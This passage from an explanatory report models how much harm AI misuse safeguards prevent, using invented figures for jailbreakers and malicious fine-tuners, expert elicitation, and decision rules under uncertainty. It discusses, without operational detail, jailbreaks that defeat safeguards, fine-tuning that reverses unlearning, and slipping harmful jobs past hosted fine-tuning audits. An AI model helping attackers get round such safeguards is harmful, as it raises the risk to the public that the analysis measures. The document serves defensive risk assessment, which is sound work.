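In other words, he makes the same progress as he would with the unprotected assistant, but later.

In an example with invented figures, there are ten attempts a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after 60 days and half after 180. Without safeguards, they make one request a day. Evading the safeguards adds two days per request, so each request takes three days. Sixty days with the protected assistant are therefore equivalent to 20 with the unprotected one, which give a 1% chance of success, and 180 days are equivalent to 60.

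| | Chance of success in 60 days | Chance of success in 180 days | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | $2.5 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | 20% | $12.5 million |
| Protected assistant | 1% | 5% | $3.0 million |

The safety case estimates that the protected assistant adds $0.5 million of harm a year. The safeguards prevent $9.5 million of harm a year compared with an unprotected assistant. To decide whether to add another safeguard, a developer would compare the harm expected under its present safeguards with the harm expected after adding the new one.

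The model rests on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests attackers make, or in what order.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.

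Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose conservative inputs. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is the hardest to reconcile with a game between developer and attacker, because it leaves out people whom the safeguards deter from starting and people whom a newly discovered jailbreak attracts.

Their developer keeps testing after launch and has one month to respond if the estimated risk is about to pass the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their illustrative inputs, risk took three months to reach the limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. They add that this kind of argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

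### Adapting it to fine-tuning

A jailbreaker may have to evade the safeguards again for each request, so *E*(*r*) grows as he makes more requests. A malicious fine-tuner puts in most of his effort once, and the model then answers as many requests as he likes, so *E*(*r*) is a constant, *C*.

This makes a large difference to the example. Suppose retraining takes ten days of work. An attacker who gives up after 60 days has 50 left to use the unrestricted model, and one who gives up after 180 has 170. If the chance of success rises in a straight line between the values given above, their chances are 4% and about 19%. The expected harm is $11.4 million a year, so the safeguard prevents only $1.1 million of harm. Retraining would have to take 120 days for the safeguard to prevent $9.5 million.

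For many existing safeguards, *C* is tiny. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a method of removing knowledge from a trained model. The assumption that attempts are independent also fails if attackers share retrained copies.

The developer has to count money and data as well as time. For open weights, it can't use the one-month response rule, because the estimate has to cover the whole period in which people will use the model and account for attacks nobody has found yet. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them, so a red team's result on the day of release is likely to overstate the money, data and time a later attack will need.

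Hosted fine-tuning falls between the two. The customer has to get a harmful job past the audit once, but he may later lose access to the model and have to start again. A red team should therefore measure how much effort it takes to get one harmful model approved and how long that model stays in service.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Red teams can't tell a developer how many attackers there are or how much money they have. Analysts of nuclear safety, who also have few accidents to learn from, fill such gaps with structured expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this practice to AI. They calculate yearly harm as

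attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Researchers first estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and other records. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For each factor, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them privately. To combine the results, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

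Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They invited 43 security experts, and nine took part. These experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, because a single scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

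In the resulting models, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, so elicitation is least reliable for the numbers that a developer can't get from a red team.

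The validation so far is limited. In one test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave all twelve to a reviewer. He objected to all three, which shows that he could spot bad estimates but not that the other nine were accurate. The simulated experts gave higher risks for more capable attackers, as they should, and matched one of two human groups well. None of these tests compares a prediction with harm that later occurred, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

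A randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work allowed a more direct check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, generalists with a strong forecasting record predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Developers should therefore not assume that harm rises in proportion to the help a retrained model gives.

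Murray and colleagues assume in their cyber models that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, so the models can't yet measure a safeguard's effect. They suggest multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets full access. For attackers who have to retrain the model themselves, that probability is 1 − *F*(*c(s)*), the share of them whose budgets cover the attack. A single probability works only if rich and poor attackers would do similar harm. Otherwise, the developer has to calculate the harm separately for each group.

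### A full estimate

Suppose 100 attackers would each do $10,000 of expected harm with a retrained copy of the developer's model. Their budgets follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of $1,000. The attack now costs $200, and the developer can take up to three steps that each multiply that cost by ten. The developer's costs for these steps are invented and include losses to legitimate users. The last column adds a substitute that costs $300 and lets an attacker do 80% as much harm.

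| Rise in attack cost | Cost of the step | Harm prevented, no substitute | Harm prevented, with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to $2,000 | $100,000 | $425,000 | $135,000 |
| $2,000 to $20,000 | $200,000 | $297,000 | $59,000 |
| $20,000 to $200,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 | $13,000 |

Without a substitute, the first step reduces the expected number of capable attackers from 79.0 to 36.4. The 42.5 who drop out would each have done $10,000 of harm. With a substitute, about 36 of them switch to it, and the safeguard prevents only $2,000 of harm from each. The other six or so have between $200 and $300, so they can't afford the substitute either.

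The developer should buy the first two steps if there is no substitute, for a net benefit of $422,000. If there is a substitute, the developer should buy only the first step, for a net benefit of $35,000.

This calculation assumes that everyone who can afford the better model uses it. If an attacker's budget is instead what the better model is worth to him, and the substitute is worth 80% of that, he will sometimes switch to the substitute while he can still afford the better model, and he will pay $300 for the substitute only if his budget is above $375. The first step then prevents about $211,000 of harm and the second only $26,000, but the best choice stays the same.

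### Changing the inputs

The next table keeps the substitute and the costs of the steps, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Prevented by the first step | Prevented by the second step | Worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $135,000 | $59,000 | First |
| Median budget is $100 | $118,000 | $13,000 | First |
| Median budget is $10,000 | $49,000 | $85,000 | Neither |
| Substitute does 50% as much harm | $244,000 | $149,000 | First |
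| Substitute does equal harm | $63,000 | 0 | Neither |
| One capable attacker in ten publishes a copy that others can use for $50 | $7,000 | $167,000 | Neither |
| 1,000 attackers | $1.35 million | $595,000 | Both |

Attackers' budgets and their willingness to share can change which step prevents more harm, while the number of attackers changes only the size of the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests comparing several imperfect models and checking whether they rank the options in the same way. Agreement on the ranking can matter more for a decision than agreement on the amount of harm. In this example the ranking depends on budgets and sharing, so the developer has good reason to investigate those first.

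Several inputs may be wrong at once. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the number of attackers is between 32 and 316, and also 90% confident that the average harm is between $3,200 and $32,000. The benefit of the first step is about $14,000 if both inputs are at their low ends and $1.35 million if both are at their high ends. If the two errors are independent, this is too wide for a 90% range, because both inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If each input also follows a lognormal distribution, the 90% range is about $27,000 to $690,000.

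The average benefit across this distribution is about $221,000, well above the central estimate of $135,000, because the benefit could be far above the centre but can't fall below zero. There is a 62% chance that the first step's benefit exceeds its $100,000 cost. A developer should report both the range and the average, because the central estimate alone would make the step look only marginally worthwhile.

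But errors are often not independent. If an AI model is easier to misuse than the developer thought, more people may try and more of them may succeed. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models ignore such links, partly because there are so many. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

### Rare catastrophic harm

An average harm of $10,000 per attacker could mean that each of the 100 attackers would do about that much, or that 99 would do none and one would do $1 million. In the second case, the benefit of a safeguard depends on one person's budget. If he has $1,500 and no substitute, the first step prevents all $1 million of harm, but if he has $1 million, none of the three steps prevents any. The calculation for 100 similar attackers would predict that the first step prevents $425,000 of harm, which is wrong for either budget.

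Catastrophic misuse is an extreme version of this problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If these estimates are right, the expected toll would rise from 300 deaths a year to 1,500. Even at the higher risk, about 98 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, so a developer could take a serious risk for decades without seeing any harm.

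Murray and colleagues ask experts to give a range for the average harm, which makes it easy to underestimate outcomes that are very unlikely but enormously damaging. They therefore advise modelling these outcomes separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

When a safeguard's effect on the probability of a catastrophe is too uncertain to estimate, a developer can calculate how large the effect must be to justify the cost. A $200,000 safeguard against a $10 billion catastrophe pays for itself if it lowers the probability by one in 50,000. Almost any expense could meet such a low threshold, so the developer also needs a specific reason to think the safeguard would stop attackers capable of causing the catastrophe.

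Jackson and colleagues warn that models built from selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they omit scenarios nobody thought of. Such a model can still help a developer compare two safeguards, but it can't support a claim that a release is safe, because that requires an upper bound.

### Choosing when budgets are unknown

A developer with too little evidence about attackers' budgets to justify any single *F* can still compare its options across several possible populations of attackers. For the example without a substitute, the table shows the developer's spending plus the remaining harm, in thousands of dollars. The spending includes all the steps needed to reach each attack cost.

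| Attack cost | Median budget $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 364 | 790 | 975 | 999 | 422 |
| $2,000 | 167 | 464 | 890 | 1,075 | 225 |
| $20,000 | 304 | 367 | 664 | 1,090 | 137 |
| $200,000 | 600 | 604 | 667 | 964 | 433 |

Under a worst-case rule, the developer picks the option whose highest total is lowest. Here that is the strongest safeguard, at $964,000. The choice depends entirely on the richest population, against which spending $600,000 lowers the total by only $35,000 compared with doing nothing. If the attackers turned out to be poor, the developer would have wasted most of the money.

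Minimax regret accounts for such waste. An option's regret is the difference between its total and the best total available for the same population. With a median budget of $100, for example, the best total is $167,000, so the $20,000 option has a regret of $137,000. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again the $20,000 one. Giving the four populations equal probability leads to the same choice.

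Both rules' choices depend on which populations the developer includes. If it added a population in which every attacker could afford even a $200,000 attack, the worst-case rule would switch from the strongest safeguard to no spending, and minimax regret would switch to the $2,000 option. A developer that uses either rule should therefore explain why it included each population, particularly the richest one.

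The developer may also be able to learn more before it commits. If the four populations are equally likely, the $20,000 option has an average total of $606,000. A developer that knew which population it faced could choose the best option each time and average $541,000. Research into attackers' budgets is therefore worth up to about $65,000 for this decision.
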